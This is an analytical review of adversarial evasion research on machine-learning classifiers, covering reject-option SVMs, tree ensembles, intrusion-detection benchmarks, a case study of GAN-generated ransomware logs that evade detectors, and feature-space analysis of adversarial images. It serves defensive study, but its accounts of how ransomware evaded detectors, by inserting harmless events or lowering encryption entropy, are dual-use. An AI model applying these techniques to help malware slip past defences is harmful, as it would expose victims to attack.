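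The experiments compared three classifiers trained on the same features: a linear SVM, an RBF SVM, and an RBF SVM with a reject option. Each had one machine per object, trained to separate that object from all the others, and the highest score decided the label. The classifier with the reject option also required the highest score to be positive and rejected the sample otherwise. In the two-class example, suppose the benign and malicious classes each have a machine with *b* = −0.2. At *g1* the benign machine scores 0.40, so the system accepts the sample as benign. At *g2* both machines score −0.2, so the system rejects it. This works because RBF scores fall back to *b* far from the data. A linear machine's score can be large and positive there, so the same condition would not help.

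Melis and colleagues used this contrast to divide evasive samples into two kinds. They attributed *blind-spot* samples to a weakness in the classification algorithm, which a defender can fix by changing the classifier without changing the network. They attributed *indistinguishable* samples, whose features match those of another class, to a weakness in the features. Fixing that weakness requires at least retraining the network.

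The attack adjusted an image's pixels to raise a wrong object's score as far as possible above the others, within a limit on the straight-line distance from the original image. The attacker either chose the wrong object in advance or accepted any wrong object, depending on the version of the attack. The attacker knew both the network and the classifier, and attacked each classifier separately.

As the limit rose, the accuracy of the linear and RBF machines fell at similar rates, so a curved boundary alone gave little protection. The decision rule may be one reason. When an image is far from all training data, every RBF score is close to its own *b*, so the machine chooses the object with the largest *b*. The machine with the reject option lost accuracy more slowly in most tests, and its accuracy even rose under very small changes. Melis and colleagues thought this was probably because slightly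 altered images jumped straight into blind spots, where the system rejected them, while larger changes gradually carried images into another class.

They also measured how sensitive the features were. They moved each training image a distance of 10 in pixel space, once in a random direction and once in an adversarial one, and recorded how far its feature vector moved.

| Change to the image | Average shift in feature space | Standard deviation |
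|---|---|---|
| Random direction | 0.022 | 0.002 |
| Adversarial direction | 2.386 | 0.386 |

The adversarial shift was about 108 times the random one. A distance of 10 is far too small to see, since Biggio and Roli report that changes to these images become barely visible only above 150 to 200. An attacker could therefore shift the features a lot before anyone would notice.

Rejection helped only against small changes because the attack raises the score of a wrong object, which is the same score the reject option tests. With a small budget, an attacker can push an image out of its own class but cannot raise any other object's score above zero. A larger budget allows both. Melis and colleagues also tried a stricter threshold that made each machine wrongly reject 5% more images of its own object. This improved security considerably, but the system also misclassified more unaltered images.

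The evidence on position is indirect because the team inferred blind spots from rejections and did not report each image's distance from each class. A low RBF score for a class usually means that the sample is far from that class's support points, but it can also mean that the sample lies between two classes, where positive and negative terms cancel. The feature shifts don't resolve this ambiguity because they measure how far a sample moved from its original image, not how close it is to other training data.

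In *Deep Neural Rejection against Adversarial Examples* (2019), Sotgiu, Demontis and colleagues found the same pattern with different networks, on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 photographs. Their attack was designed to avoid the reject region. They compared an undefended network with two defences, one using an RBF SVM on the last layer and one combining RBF SVMs on three layers. Both defences rejected 10% of unaltered images. As the changes to the images grew, the defences at first rejected more of them, then failed once the altered images had features like those of the training data. Both still outperformed the undefended network, and the three-layer version did slightly better than the one-layer version.

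Sotgiu and colleagues counted a rejection as an error on unaltered images but as a success on attacked ones, so accuracy could rise at the start of an attack without the classifier recognising any more images. Similar scoring may also explain part of the initial rise in the iCub results. They point out that every defence must fail if the attacker can change an input without limit, since the attacker could substitute an image of another class. They therefore compare defences by the size of change at which each fails.

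*Deep-RBF Networks Revisited* (2018) builds the distance rule into the network itself by replacing the usual linear output layer with one based on distance. A reject option then makes each class's region finite. Relatively few adversarial examples transferred between these networks and ordinary ones. However, training with a different output layer also changes the features, so this comparison, unlike the iCub experiment, does not isolate the effect of the decision rule.

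### Tree ensembles and the smallest successful change

Tree-based classifiers can fail close to the training data as well as far from it. Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2016), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, measured how little an attacker has to change an image to alter a classifier's answer. They trained seven models to tell handwritten 2s from 6s and chose 100 test images that all seven classified correctly. For each image and model, they searched for the smallest successful change by four measures: the number of pixels changed, the total change, the straight-line distance, and the largest change to any pixel.

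Boosted trees and random forests were the easiest to evade on all four measures, although their test errors were only 0.25% and 0.20%. The RBF SVM, with a test error of 0.25%, appeared to be the hardest to evade. A neural network, also with a test error of 0.25%, ranked between the SVM and the two tree-based models.

In the single-split tree, moving a malicious sample from (2.01, 0) to (1.99, 0) changes the output from 98% malicious to 98% benign, whereas the linear score only moves from 0.01 to −0.01. An ensemble smooths these jumps by adding up many trees, but an attacker can still gain by pushing each of several pixels just past a threshold. The resulting samples remain close to where they started, so a reject option based on distance would be unlikely to flag them. The failure also has little to do with how a tree behaves in its outermost leaves.

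The comparison was slightly uneven because Kantchelian and colleagues used an exact method for the tree ensembles, guaranteed to find the smallest evasive change, but had only approximate searches for the RBF SVM and the neural network. Those searches may miss a smaller change. The trees' fragility is therefore well established for this task, but the RBF SVM's lead in robustness is less certain.

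They also retrained the boosted trees on adversarial examples, generating more than 11 million over 1,000 rounds of training. Each could differ from its original in at most 28 pixels. Measured by the number of changed pixels, the retrained model became the hardest to evade, ahead of the RBF SVM. On the other three measures, it became easier to evade than the original boosted trees.

### Eleven classifiers on NSL-KDD

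Most of the experiments described so far attacked each classifier separately. This tests how well each one resists an attack aimed at it, but the classifiers are then tested on different samples. Chen and colleagues instead made one batch of samples and ran it through seven ransomware detectors. If the classifiers in such a test also use the same features, differences in detection rate must come from their trained decision rules.

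In *Adversarial Machine Learning in Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, Alhajjar, Maxwell and Bastian (2020) tested eleven classifiers on the same batches of evasive samples. Their main dataset was NSL-KDD, a collection of network traffic records whose test set includes 12,828 malicious ones. After preprocessing, each record had about 120 features, of which an attacker could alter 29 without breaking the connection. Most of those 29 could only increase, because an attacker can pad traffic with empty packets but cannot safely remove content.

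The team altered the malicious records in four ways. Particle swarm optimisation moves a group of candidate records towards the best ones found so far. A genetic algorithm recombines and mutates candidates over many generations. A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains a generator to produce the altered features. The fourth, a baseline, makes random increases and keeps the best of 250 attempts. The table shows the percentage of malicious records that each classifier labelled normal, rounded to whole numbers.

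| Classifier | Unaltered | Particle swarm | Genetic algorithm | GAN | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | 36 | 94 | 100 | 86 | 46 |
| Decision tree | 47 | 92 | 92 | 93 | 91 |
| Naive Bayes | 41 | 83 | 88 | 48 | 80 |
| Nearest neighbour | 35 | 55 | 68 | 48 | 69 |
| Random forest | 38 | 34 | 46 | 86 | 46 |
| Neural network | 27 | 44 | 78 | 86 | 39 |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 32 | 1 | 6 | 66 | 33 |
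| Logistic regression | 38 | 14 | 24 | 34 | 37 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 40 | 100 | 97 | 55 | 96 |
| Quadratic discriminant analysis | 44 | 56 | 68 | 67 | 62 |
| Bagged classifier | 29 | 55 | 56 | 62 | 42 |

The single decision tree failed under every method. Gradient-boosted trees, which belong to the same family, missed only 1% of the particle-swarm records but 66% of the GAN records. Random forests did no worse on the particle-swarm records than on unaltered traffic, but missed 86% of the GAN records. The SVM was among the worst. Judging by its settings, it probably used an RBF kernel, which would make it the same kind of classifier that had looked strongest on handwritten digits.

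The ranking partly reflects how Alhajjar and colleagues chose the records. The particle swarm and the genetic algorithm searched for records that would be labelled normal by a vote of the classifiers in the first four rows (SVM, decision tree, naive Bayes and nearest neighbour). The attacks therefore targeted those four directly, but not the other seven. On average, the genetic algorithm's records evaded the four targeted classifiers 87% of the time and the other seven 54%. For the GAN, which used the vote less directly, the averages were 69% and 65%. Alhajjar and colleagues partly attribute the success of the particle swarm and the genetic algorithm to using the vote this way.

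Classifier family does not explain the remaining differences either. Logistic regression and linear discriminant analysis both draw flat boundaries, yet the particle-swarm records evaded logistic regression 14% of the time and linear discriminant analysis almost always. An attack changes a linear classifier's score by the sum of each feature's weight times the change in that feature. If an attacker can mostly only increase features, the attack moves the score toward "malicious" when the weights on those features are positive and toward "benign" when they are negative. Two linear classifiers trained on the same data can differ in these weights, particularly when several features carry similar information and accuracy on ordinary data hardly depends on how the weight is divided among them.

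Comparing classifiers on the same samples can help show where those samples sit relative to the training data. Gradient-boosted trees caught 99% of the particle-swarm records, while linear discriminant analysis missed nearly all of them. Both classifiers had the same features, so the attack had probably not made the records indistinguishable from normal traffic. Confirming this would also require the boosted trees' false-alarm rate, because a classifier that flags every unfamiliar record would catch them too. Even if the trees did distinguish the records from normal traffic, that would not show whether the records lay in a blind spot or between the classes. Alhajjar and colleagues did not measure distances to the training data and left the reasons for the differences in robustness to future work.

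The table also mixes evasive misses with ordinary errors. The eleven classifiers missed 37% of unaltered malicious records on average, so a rate of 46% under attack is a small increase. On the team's second dataset, UNSW-NB15, the average for unaltered malicious records was only 5%, and the ranking under attack was different. Gradient-boosted trees missed at least 98% of the altered records under every method, and logistic regression missed between 72% and 91%. Linear discriminant analysis did better than logistic regression under all four methods, after doing worse under all four on NSL-KDD. The NSL-KDD table therefore ranks trained classifiers on one set of features and attacks, and offers little guidance about families in general. The change in ranking is not a failed replication, because the two datasets contain different attacks and mostly different features.

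Alhajjar and colleagues advise against using SVMs and decision trees for intrusion detection. Their evidence is fairly strong for single decision trees, which missed at least 91% of altered records under every attack method on both datasets. It is weaker for SVMs, since the GAN's records evaded the SVM only 22% of the time on UNSW-NB15.

### Comparisons from 2026

Recent comparisons in intrusion detection still disagree, most sharply about tree-based classifiers. *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) compares a random forest with two neural networks. The forest was the most accurate on unaltered traffic, at 99.98%, but its accuracy fell to 27% under the fast gradient sign method with a change of at most 0.01 per feature. A convolutional network was still 96% accurate under the same attack. Overall accuracy was a poor guide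 even on unaltered traffic, where all three models scored above 99% but none could reliably detect ARP spoofing attacks, and the forest failed on them completely.

*Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) reports nearly the opposite ranking on a corrected version of CIC-IDS2017, another traffic dataset. Its score is each model's worst result over all adversarial attacks with changes of up to 0.2, averaged over six families of network attack. A random forest scored 99.5% and XGBoost 99.4%, compared with 84.7% for a convolutional network and 88.4% for a transformer. The paper concludes that tree ensembles are the safer choice, but only for its own data and threat model.

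The attack method may explain part of this conflict. A tree's output is constant within each leaf, so it has no useful gradient, and a gradient attack has to use a substitute model or an estimate. The attack's success then depends on how well the substitute matches the forest. A forest may appear robust only because the attack was weak, as happened with the neural networks in the 2013 PDF experiment. The limits of 0.01 and 0.2 are also hard to compare because their meaning depends on how each study scaled its features.

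*Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* (2026) tests classifiers on transferred samples, which are made against one model and tried on others. LightGBM (a boosted-tree method), a neural network and gradient-boosted trees performed best. Random forests, logistic regression and two other boosted-tree methods, XGBoost and CatBoost, were in the middle. The Gaussian classifiers, naive Bayes and the two forms of discriminant analysis, were weakest. The score combines the attack's success rate with general classification performance, so their low position does not reflect evasion alone. In the UNSW-NB15 experiment of 2020, quadratic discriminant analysis was one of the harder classifiers to evade, even though it missed more unaltered attacks than most.

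Robustness to altered versions of known attacks does not carry over to new kinds of attack. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* tests each model on attack families left out of its training data and finds that the robustness score would overstate detection of these families by 24 to 72 points. The random forest and XGBoost, both tree ensembles, had almost the same robustness, but in a check over five training runs the score overstated detection by 23.6 points for the random forest and 59.5 for XGBoost.

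## Case report: seven ransomware detectors and machine-generated attack logs

The intrusion-detection comparisons show which classifiers miss a given batch of samples, but not where in latent space the missed samples lie. Chen and colleagues at Intel Labs examined both in their ransomware study, released in 2018 and revised in 2019.

### The logs and the detectors

The study concerns ransomware that encrypts a victim's files and demands payment for the key. The team downloaded samples that had reached VirusTotal, a malware-sharing service, around late 2017. They ran each one on a physical computer containing decoy documents while a program recorded every file event. If a sample modified the decoys, its log went into the malicious set. The benign logs came from about a hundred ordinary applications, such as browsers and office software, and from a few months of background Windows activity,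 such as backups and updates.

The team reduced each event to a code from 1 to 9. Deleting, creating and renaming a file have one code each, and changing a file's contents has six, depending on the file's entropy, a measure of how random its contents look. Encryption pushes entropy close to its maximum of 1. Each log became a sequence of 3,000 codes, with zeros added to the end of shorter logs. The training set held 1,292 benign and 3,736 malicious logs, and the test set held 324 and 934.

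Seven classifiers trained directly on these sequences varied widely in accuracy. Text-CNN, a convolutional network that slides short filters along a sequence to detect patterns among neighbouring items, was the most accurate at 98.9%, ahead of a random forest (93.5%), XGBoost (93.1%) and naive Bayes (87.0%). Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) and a linear SVM reached only 50.5% and 44.2%, below the 74.2% that labelling every log malicious would score on this test set.

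The team then retrained the other six classifiers on the 32 features from Text-CNN's last pooling layer. All six now reached at least 96.7%. Text-CNN's output layer is a linear classifier on the same features, so the experiment compares seven decision rules in one latent space.

### The generated logs

The study assumes an attacker who knows the training data but nothing about the detectors, and simulates this attacker with a generative adversarial network. The generator turns 100 random numbers and a class label into a log segment, while a second network learns to distinguish generated segments from real ones and malicious segments from benign ones.

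Training on whole logs failed, so the team cut them into segments of 784 codes and arranged each segment as a 28-by-28 grid. This let them use a network design that already worked for images. They generated 5,029 malicious segments, rounded every value to the nearest code, and joined the segments at random into 1,257 logs. A log of 3,000 codes needs four segments, and 5,029 segments make 1,257 sets of four with one left over, so each segment probably appears in only one log.

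The generator received no feedback from any detector, and the team did not select logs for their ability to evade. In most of the attacks described earlier, the attacker searched for inputs that a classifier gets wrong, so the scale of the failure is more surprising here.

### Detection rates

| Detector | Benign test logs flagged (of 324) | Real ransomware missed (of 934) | Generated logs caught (of 1,257) |
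|---|---|---|---|
| Text-CNN | 12 | 1 | 0 |
| Linear SVM | 14 | 1 | 0 |
| LDA | 16 | 1 | 0 |
| Naive Bayes | 36 | 6 | 0 |
| XGBoost | 17 | 3 | 16 or 160 |
| Random forest | 18 | 3 | 457 (36.35%) |
| RBF SVM | 9 | 4 | 1,257 (100%) |

The counts for real logs are calculated from the paper's published rates, some of which need correcting. The RBF SVM's printed false-alarm rate of 2.28% does not match a whole number of logs. Its accuracy and detection rate together imply 9 false alarms, or 2.78%. Text-CNN's printed rate of 3.0% would mean about 10 false alarms, but its F-score, a combined measure of accuracy on one class, implies 12. XGBoost's printed rates fit its accuracy only if benign logs are the class being detected. The 0.32% listed as its false-alarm rate is therefore the share of ransomware it missed, and it flagged about 5% of benign logs.

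The XGBoost result on generated logs contains a plainer error. The paper lists 16 logs caught and a detection rate of 12.73%, but 16 of 1,257 is 1.27%. A rate of 12.73% would be 160 logs, so the count may be missing a zero. *Understanding the efficacy, reliability and resiliency of computer vision techniques* (Chen, 2019), an overview by the study's lead author, also gives the rate as 0.1273. That makes 160 more likely, though the overview may have copied the figure. XGBoost missed at least 87% of the logs in either case.

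Accuracy on real data did not predict these differences. By the corrected counts, the RBF SVM and Text-CNN each made 13 errors on the 1,258 real test logs, but one caught every generated log and the other caught none.

### Where the generated logs lie

Chen and colleagues measured the straight-line distance from the generated logs to the malicious and benign training logs, once using the raw sequences of 3,000 codes and once using the 32 latent features. They present the results as density plots with the means marked. The generated logs were much closer to the malicious training logs in the raw space, but much closer to the benign ones in the latent space. Real ransomware from the test set was closer to the malicious training logs in both spaces.

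The team took the reversal as a sign that the generated logs lie in Text-CNN's blind spot. In this interpretation, the logs resemble ransomware before feature extraction, but the feature extractor moves them towards the benign class, so the classifiers that rely on its features misclassify them.

The raw distances in this comparison are weak evidence because they depend partly on arbitrary event codes and on log length. A content change with entropy above 0.9 has code 2, one unit from deletion (code 1) but four from a content change with entropy between 0.8 and 0.9 (code 6). Renumbering the events would alter every distance without altering any log. Padding also adds to the distance between a long log and a short one, since they differ at nearly every position where only one has events.

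The latent-space analysis lacks a baseline because the team plotted how far real ransomware lies from the training data, but not how far new benign logs do. Like *g2* in the earlier example, the generated logs could be closer to the benign class than to the malicious one and still lie far from both. Their closeness to the benign class may also partly repeat the information in the label that Text-CNN's linear output layer gave them.

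The detection rates locate the generated logs more precisely than the distances do. Text-CNN labelled all 1,257 generated logs benign and the RBF SVM labelled them all malicious, so they all lie in the part of the latent space where Text-CNN predicts benign and the SVM predicts malicious. At most 10 of the 1,258 real test logs can lie there: the 9 benign logs that the SVM flagged and the one ransomware log that Text-CNN missed. Chen and colleagues do not make this argument, but it follows from their figures.

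This is evidence for a blind spot, meaning a region with little data, and against the idea that the generated logs look just like benign ones. If the generated logs had been spread through the latent space like real benign logs, the SVM would have flagged about 35 of them. In the terms Melis and colleagues used for the iCub robot, the features still distinguish these logs from benign ones, so a defender could catch them by changing only the classifier.

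The generated logs may lie in a gap between the classes or somewhere remote from both. The team's PCA plots suggest a gap, since they place the logs near a flat boundary, on the benign side. But the plots show only three of the 32 dimensions, and the logs could be far from all the training data in any of the other 29.

### The nonlinear-boundary explanation

Chen and colleagues suggest that the RBF SVM succeeded because its boundary in the latent space is nonlinear. A nonlinear boundary may have been necessary, since the three detectors with flat boundaries all failed completely, but it was not sufficient. Random forest and XGBoost also have nonlinear boundaries, yet random forest missed 64% of the generated logs and XGBoost missed at least 87%. Naive Bayes, which usually has a curved boundary when the features are continuous, caught none.

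The form of the nonlinearity is a better candidate explanation. Unlike a tree ensemble, an RBF SVM with a positive bias labels anything far from its training data as malicious, as it did with *g2*. The SVM may have caught the generated logs only because they were far from the training data.

In *Specialized Support Vector Machines for Open-set Recognition*, Mendes Júnior, Boult and colleagues (2016) study classifiers that must handle inputs from classes absent from training. They prove that the region an RBF SVM labels positive is bounded if and only if the bias is negative. The bias can have either sign in practice, depending on the training data, so a defender cannot tell from the RBF kernel alone which way the detector will fail.

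Chen and colleagues do not report the bias or test this reading, but another of their results makes it plausible. When they trained the RBF SVM on the raw sequences, it labeled 99.7% of the benign test logs and 99.8% of the ransomware logs malicious. Its scores still helped distinguish the two classes, since a randomly chosen ransomware log outscored a randomly chosen benign one about 91% of the time. A positive bias with small contributions from the stored training logs would produce both results, because the bias would keep almost every score above zero while the contributions preserved the ranking.

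The imbalance in the training data would push the bias in that direction. Consider the extreme case in which every log is similar only to itself, so that the score of a training log is its own weight, counted as negative for benign logs, plus the bias *b*. Training aims for a score of 1 on malicious logs and −1 on benign ones, which requires weights of 1 − *b* and 1 + *b*. An SVM must also give the two classes equal total weight, so

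3,736(1 − *b*) = 1,292(1 + *b*),

and *b* is about 0.49. SVMs normally cap the weights, which changes this figure but not its sign. Such a machine labels all its training data correctly and every new log malicious.

This calculation applies at most to the raw space. In the latent space, the logs of each class cluster together, the SVM works well on real data, and its bias could be positive or negative. If the bias is negative, the SVM can only have caught the generated logs through their similarity to stored ransomware, and its success would mean much more. Publishing the bias would help a great deal to settle the question.

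Another test would be to run the RBF SVM on benign logs from the same generator, which the team set aside because an attacker has no use for them. If the SVM labelled these logs malicious too, it would be reacting to something all generated logs share, or to their unfamiliarity. If it labelled them benign, a default to the malicious label would be a poor explanation.

If the SVM labels unfamiliar logs as malicious, it will also flag new harmless software. Its low false-alarm rate on the test set is only weak evidence against this, because all the benign logs came from the same hundred or so applications and the same kinds of background activity. The team proposed combining the scores of XGBoost and the RBF SVM to cover more of the space. XGBoost could not add any detections on the generated logs, because the SVM had already caught them all.

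### Are the generated logs really ransomware?

A detection rate assumes that every generated log is malicious. No program produced these logs and no file was encrypted, so the team needed another way to support the label. They used short sequences of consecutive events, called *n*-grams, and gave each generated segment a quality ratio:

*q* = (*n*-grams found only in malicious test logs) / (*n*-grams found only in benign test logs).

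Suppose a segment contains 100 distinct five-event sequences. Sixty occur in both classes of test log, 19 only in malicious logs, 10 only in benign logs, and 11 in neither. Then *q* is 19/10, or 1.9, and the other 71 sequences don't affect it. The team required a ratio of at least 1.5. For every sequence length from three to seven events, the lowest ratio among the 5,029 segments was 1.9, so the team discarded no segments.

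A strength of the check is that the generator never had access to the test logs, so matches with them cannot come from copying. But the test set contains 934 malicious logs and only 324 benign ones, and a larger collection tends to contain more distinct sequences. If the number of sequences exclusive to a class grew in proportion to its number of logs, a segment that favored neither class would score about 2.9, well above the minimum of 1.9. Real growth is probably slower because logs are repetitive, so the neutral value is unknown. Measuring the ratio on real benign segments, or against equal numbers of malicious and benign test logs, would provide a baseline.

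In their revised version, Chen and colleagues describe a program that carries out a generated sequence. It renames a file when the sequence lists a rename and encrypts a victim's file when the sequence lists a high-entropy content change. They report that the recorded events were very close to the generated sequence and could still evade detection. Ransomware could therefore behave as a generated log describes.

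Harmless software might behave that way too. In a follow-up paper, *Towards a Resilient Machine Learning Classifier* (2020), two of the four original researchers, Yang and Sahita, traced some of their detector's false alarms to benign programs that delete or rename many files or write high-entropy data. A sequence of file events does not fully determine whether the program behind it is malicious. If most of the generated logs resemble benign software more than ransomware, then Text-CNN labelled them correctly and the RBF SVM raised 1,257 false alarms. The quality ratio makes this less likely but, without a baseline, cannot rule it out.

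### Artefacts of cutting and joining

The way the team built the generated logs may also have given them features that no real log has. Yang and Sahita call such a discrepancy a "synthetic gap" and warn that it arises easily in event logs, where one event often has to follow another. A generator that ignores those dependencies can produce sequences that no program would.

The padding zeros are one likely source. Three segments cover the first 2,352 codes of a log, which leaves 648 for the fourth, so the fourth segment of every real log ends in at least 136 zeros. If the generator learned to reproduce that pattern, random joining would put most such segments somewhere other than the end. The log would then contain a run of padding followed by more events, which cannot happen in a real log.

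Rounding is another, because the generator treats the codes as quantities, like pixel brightness. An output halfway between file creation (5) and renaming (7) becomes code 6, a content change with fairly high entropy, which is unrelated to either.

Even one unusual passage could set a feature's value, because the pooling layer in the standard Text-CNN design keeps only each filter's strongest response in the sequence. The quality ratio would not reveal this, because the team computed it on segments before joining them. Computing it on a finished log would make little difference, since the three joins affect only 18 of the 2,994 seven-event sequences.

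Yang and Sahita provide some evidence that disorder alone is not enough to hide ransomware. They rearranged a ransomware log that their own detector, a recurrent network, had given a maliciousness score of 0.96. The score fell to 0.83 when they moved the second half to the front, 0.81 when they reversed the events, and 0.88 when they shuffled them. The detector still labelled all three versions malicious. However, a recurrent network processes a sequence differently from Text-CNN, and none of these changes puts padding in the middle of a log. A direct test would be to cut real ransomware logs into the same segments, join them at random, and run them through the seven detectors.

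### One extractor and one batch

The seven detection rates are not independent, because all the detectors depend on the same 32 features from one trained network, and a fault in those features can affect all of them at once. Sharing features makes the decision rules easier to compare, but the results are weak evidence of how common such failures are. Retraining Text-CNN from a different random start would produce different features, and the RBF SVM might no longer stand out.

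The team had trained random forest and XGBoost models on raw sequences, and both were about 93% accurate on real logs. If these models had caught most of the generated logs, the misses would probably be due to Text-CNN's features rather than the decision rules. But the team tested the generated logs only on detectors based on Text-CNN, reasoning that resilience is worth measuring only in a highly effective detector and that a defender would most likely choose one of these.

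The batch may also contain less variety than its size suggests. Five of the seven detectors each gave all 1,257 logs the same label, which would be likely if the logs formed a compact group in the latent space. In that case, a detection rate of 0% or 100% mainly reflects which side of a boundary the group fell on, and another training run of the generator could reverse it. The logs are not all identical, since the random forest caught 36% of them. The distances between the generated logs would show how compact the group is.

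### Follow-ups with altered ransomware

Yang and Sahita replaced the generator with a simulated ransomware program that really encrypted files, which removed the doubt about labels. They trained a recurrent network and a linear SVM on similar logs, and both were about 98% accurate. In live use, the detectors raised false alarms on some applications, missed some ransomware when they had only a short window of events, and often failed to detect an attack early. The simulated attacker knew that the detectors used file events and entropy but did not know the models. It soon evaded them by adding harmless events or lowering the entropy of the encrypted files. After the detectors were retrained several times on the attacks they had missed, the attacker could no longer evade them easily.

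The study used integrated gradients to explain a miss by the events in the log instead of the log's position relative to the training data. This method gradually changes the input from a blank baseline to the real log and adds up how strongly the score responds to each event along the way. Inserting six harmless events between malicious ones lowered the recurrent network's score from 0.96 to 0.01 and reduced a malicious event's contribution to less than a tenth of its earlier value. With up to five inserted, the score was still 0.84.

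This explanation and the latent-space one are compatible and complement each other. The event contributions show what an attacker would have to do, but not whether the altered log resembles benign training data. Tracking the log's latent features as the number of inserted events rises from zero to six would connect the two explanations. It would also show whether the sudden drop after the fifth event reflects a large change in the features or a small one that crosses a boundary.

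More recent ransomware studies also alter real behaviour. *Agentic SABRE* (2026) tests a detector on storage and memory activity. Slowing encryption by the test's maximum setting lowered the detection rate from 87.9% to 81.7%, and masking memory activity lowered it to 84.7%. With encryption slowed by half the maximum, detection was 80.9% for WannaCry but stayed above 95% for Ryuk and Conti. *Hardware-Assisted Multi-Stage Ransomware Detection with Adaptive Machine Learning* (2026) compares four detectors on programs altered with pauses, reordered system calls and substituted instructions. The paper's own detector, which was trained on altered samples, had an accuracy of 88.3%, about 4 points below its result on unaltered programs. An older detector, RWArmor, fell to about 59% on one type of ransomware.

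None of these studies repeats the seven-detector experiment, and they use different detectors and data from Chen and colleagues. The two from 2026 report partial losses, whereas Text-CNN failed on every generated log. Altered ransomware keeps much of the original program's behaviour, but a network trained on fragments produced the generated logs in their entirety. Some of the difference in results may therefore be due to the generated logs being unrealistic.

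## Tracing adversarial images through the layers of a network

In the ransomware study, the generated logs were closer to ransomware in the raw sequences and closer to benign software in the 32 latent features. The switch happened somewhere inside Text-CNN, but Chen and colleagues did not measure the layers in between. Researchers studying image classifiers have examined the intermediate layers of their networks. They pass an adversarial image through a network, record its feature vector at each layer, and find the training images with the nearest feature vectors there. The labels of these neighbours indicate which class the image is near at that layer. The researchers do the same with unaltered test images as a baseline.

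Most of this work dates from 2015 to 2022 and uses networks that are now small or outdated.

### Matching an image's features to those of an unrelated image

Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, tested how far an attacker can move an image in latent space without visibly changing it. They took a source image and an unrelated guide image, then altered the source until its features at a chosen layer resembled the guide's. If φ(*x*) is the feature vector of image *x* at that layer, the attack minimises

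‖φ(*x*) − φ(guide)‖²,

while keeping every pixel within δ of its value in the source. The team usually set δ to 10 on a scale of 0 to 255, which left almost no visible distortion. The attack does not use class labels.

Most of the experiments used CaffeNet, an early network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. Its penultimate layer, FC7, has 4,096 features. When the team took 100 random pairs and altered each source image to match its guide at this layer, CaffeNet assigned the altered image to the guide's class in 95 cases and never to the source's class. In a larger set of pairs, only 8% of the altered images were closer to their source than two images of the source's class typically are to each other.

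A sample can be close to one member of a class without being typical of that class, so Sabour and colleagues also compared the nearest neighbours of the altered image with those of the guide. The two images had the same three nearest neighbours, not counting the guide itself, in 71% of pairs for CaffeNet and in 72% to 91% for five other networks.

They then used two measures of whether the altered image was an inlier, meaning a typical point for its neighbourhood. Both start from 15 of the guide's 20 nearest neighbours. One measure fits a Gaussian model to these neighbours, concentrated around a flat surface, and centres it on the guide. It then compares the altered image's likelihood under this model with the guide's. The other measure compares directions:

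Ω(*z*) = (1/*k*) Σ (*x*ᵢ − *z*)·(*x*ᵢ − *u*) / (‖*x*ᵢ − *z*‖ ‖*x*ᵢ − *u*‖),

where *z* is the altered image's feature vector, *u* is the guide's, and *x*₁, …, *x*ₖ are the reference neighbours. Ω equals 1 when the directions from *z* to the neighbours match those from *u*. It is lower for a point far outside the group, from which all the neighbours lie in roughly the same direction.

The team compared the altered images with the guide's other close neighbours and with its 41st to 50th nearest neighbours, and concluded from both measures that the altered images were inliers. But both scores are highest at the guide itself, so a high score partly reflects how close the altered image is to the guide.

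An image can therefore lie among images of the wrong class in latent space even though its pixels have barely changed. Such an image is indistinguishable from that class in Melis and colleagues' sense, so training a new classifier on the same features would not help. Its position is specific to the attacked network, though. On average, other networks misclassified 54% of the altered images, but usually not as the guide's class.

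Unlike the feature-matched images, images from attacks that aim only for a wrong label did not lie close to their nearest neighbours, and the Gaussian model described them poorly. They also kept more of the source's internal activity. The table gives the percentage of units active for either the source or the altered image that were active for both.

| CaffeNet layer | Feature-matched images | Images optimised for a wrong label |
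|---|---|---|
| Convolution 1 | 78 | 94 |
| Convolution 3 | 60 | 85 |
| Convolution 5 | 33 | 70 |
| FC7 | 12 | 39 |

In both cases, the altered image resembles its source in the early layers and diverges from it later.

Sabour and colleagues also repeated the attack on untrained copies of CaffeNet with random weights. The next table shows the altered image's average distance from the guide as a fraction of the source's.

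| Layer and weights | δ = 5 | δ = 10 | δ = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution 2, trained | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.45 |
| Convolution 2, random | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.61 |
| FC7, trained | 0.32 | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| FC7, random | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.04 |

A random network has no training data, so gaps in the data cannot explain why the attack works on it. Sabour and colleagues suggest that the network's structure may be partly responsible. Training data could still play a role in other kinds of evasion, because moving an image's features towards those of a guide image is a different task from finding a region that a trained classifier labels wrongly.

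For handwritten digits and low-resolution images, the team sometimes had to allow changes so large that traces of the guide became visible. The main CaffeNet tests used thousands of guides but only 20 source images, five of them chosen by hand, so they are stronger evidence about the range of possible targets than about the range of images an attacker can move toward them.

### Distances to the original and target classes

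Dong, Su and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Adversarial Examples*, measured where ordinary label-changing attacks leave an image. They made 500,000 adversarial images by attacking three networks together, aiming each of 50,000 photographs at the ten classes the networks considered least likely. At the last convolutional layer, they computed two ratios:

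*r*₁ = (mean distance from the adversarial image to real images of its original class) / (mean distance between real images of that class)

*r*₂ = (mean distance from the adversarial image to real images of the target class) / (mean distance between real images of the two classes).

An image that the attack had not moved would score about 1 on both. The averages below come from the original networks and from versions the team retrained on adversarial images, with a penalty for any difference between an adversarial image's features and those of the image it was made from.

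| Network | *r*₁ | *r*₂ | *r*₁ after retraining | *r*₂ after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 1.07 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| VGG-16 | 1.26 | 0.73 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| ResNet-18 | 1.34 | 0.76 | 0.98 | 0.87 |

In the original networks, the adversarial images had moved away from their own class and towards the target class. The ratios do not show which class was closer, because they have different denominators. Suppose that in ResNet-18 two images of the original class are 10 units apart on average. If images of the two classes are 15 units apart on average, the average adversarial image is 13.4 units from its original class and 11.4 from the target. If they are 20 units apart, the adversarial image is 15.2 units from the target, so it is closer to its original class.

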